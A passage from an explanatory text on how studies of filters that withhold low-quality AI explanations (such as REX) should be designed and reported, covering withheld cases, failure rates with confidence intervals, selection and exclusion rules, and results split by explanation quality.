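With these plausibility labels, REX would also learn to withhold explanations that reveal discrimination. For the reoffending data, the features that should not matter are sex and race, so an explanation that gives weight to both counts as low quality even if the model really uses them. REX might have withheld the explanation that exposed the classifier's reliance on snow for a similar reason. REX also withholds the prediction, so a person decides the case instead, but developers and auditors still need to see what the filter removes.

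Stradiotti and colleagues did not test whether withholding explanations improves people's decisions. A study of this should show participants what passes the filter, since this is what users would see, and include the withheld cases as decisions that participants make alone. Suppose a system withholds 25% of cases, and participants are right on 80% of the cases it shows and 65% of those it withholds, for an overall accuracy of 76.25%. If a comparison group that gets every prediction without an explanation is right 77% of the time, the filter has not helped, although a report on the shown cases alone would suggest a gain of 3 points.

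A study that filters out low-quality explanations should report the share of cases withheld, the share of shown explanations that are bad, and the number of good explanations withheld. To find the bad explanations that get through, researchers need a test that the filter does not use. Otherwise, an explanation that the filter wrongly scores as faithful will also pass the test.

### What a report should state

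A report should first state which test was used to identify bad explanations, its pass mark, and whether it measures faithfulness, stability or plausibility. It must also describe how the researchers produced the explanations, including how they filled in missing features if they used SHAP. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. They also advise using several tests of faithfulness and reporting where the results differ.

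A study should report the failure rate with its numerator, denominator and a confidence interval. "10% of explanations failed" could mean 2 out of 20, with a 95% interval of 3% to 30%, or 20 out of 200, with the narrower interval given earlier. Even if none of 20 explanations fails, the true rate could be as high as 16%. A study that oversamples bad explanations should report both their share in the study and their estimated share in actual use.

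Researchers should describe their selection rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it, including the pool of cases, how they sampled from it, the random seed, and whether participants saw the same set or separate ones. They should also report when they fixed the rule and whether they drew any other samples.

Exclusions can change the result as much as selection can. Shymanski and colleagues dropped puzzles that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes, which removed 163 of the 371 test attempts. These exclusions depend on performance, so they could hide the effect of an explanation that makes people give up. The groups lost similar shares (43% to 44%), which makes a large bias less likely, but readers can judge this only because the paper reports the numbers for each group. Stradiotti and colleagues removed disputed explanations, which cut their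 sample by 32%. In both cases, reporting results with and without the exclusions would show how much the findings depend on them.

Finally, the report should split its results by explanation quality and by whether the prediction was right, and give the number of responses in each group. An overall gain of 4.5 points might come from explanations that all help a little, or from good ones that help by 6 points and bad ones that hurt by 9. The split also lets others apply the results to their own systems, if they use the same test and their users would react in the same way. In the invented case, a hospital whose explanations fail 25% of the time could expect its doctors to gain 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 points, half of what the study found.
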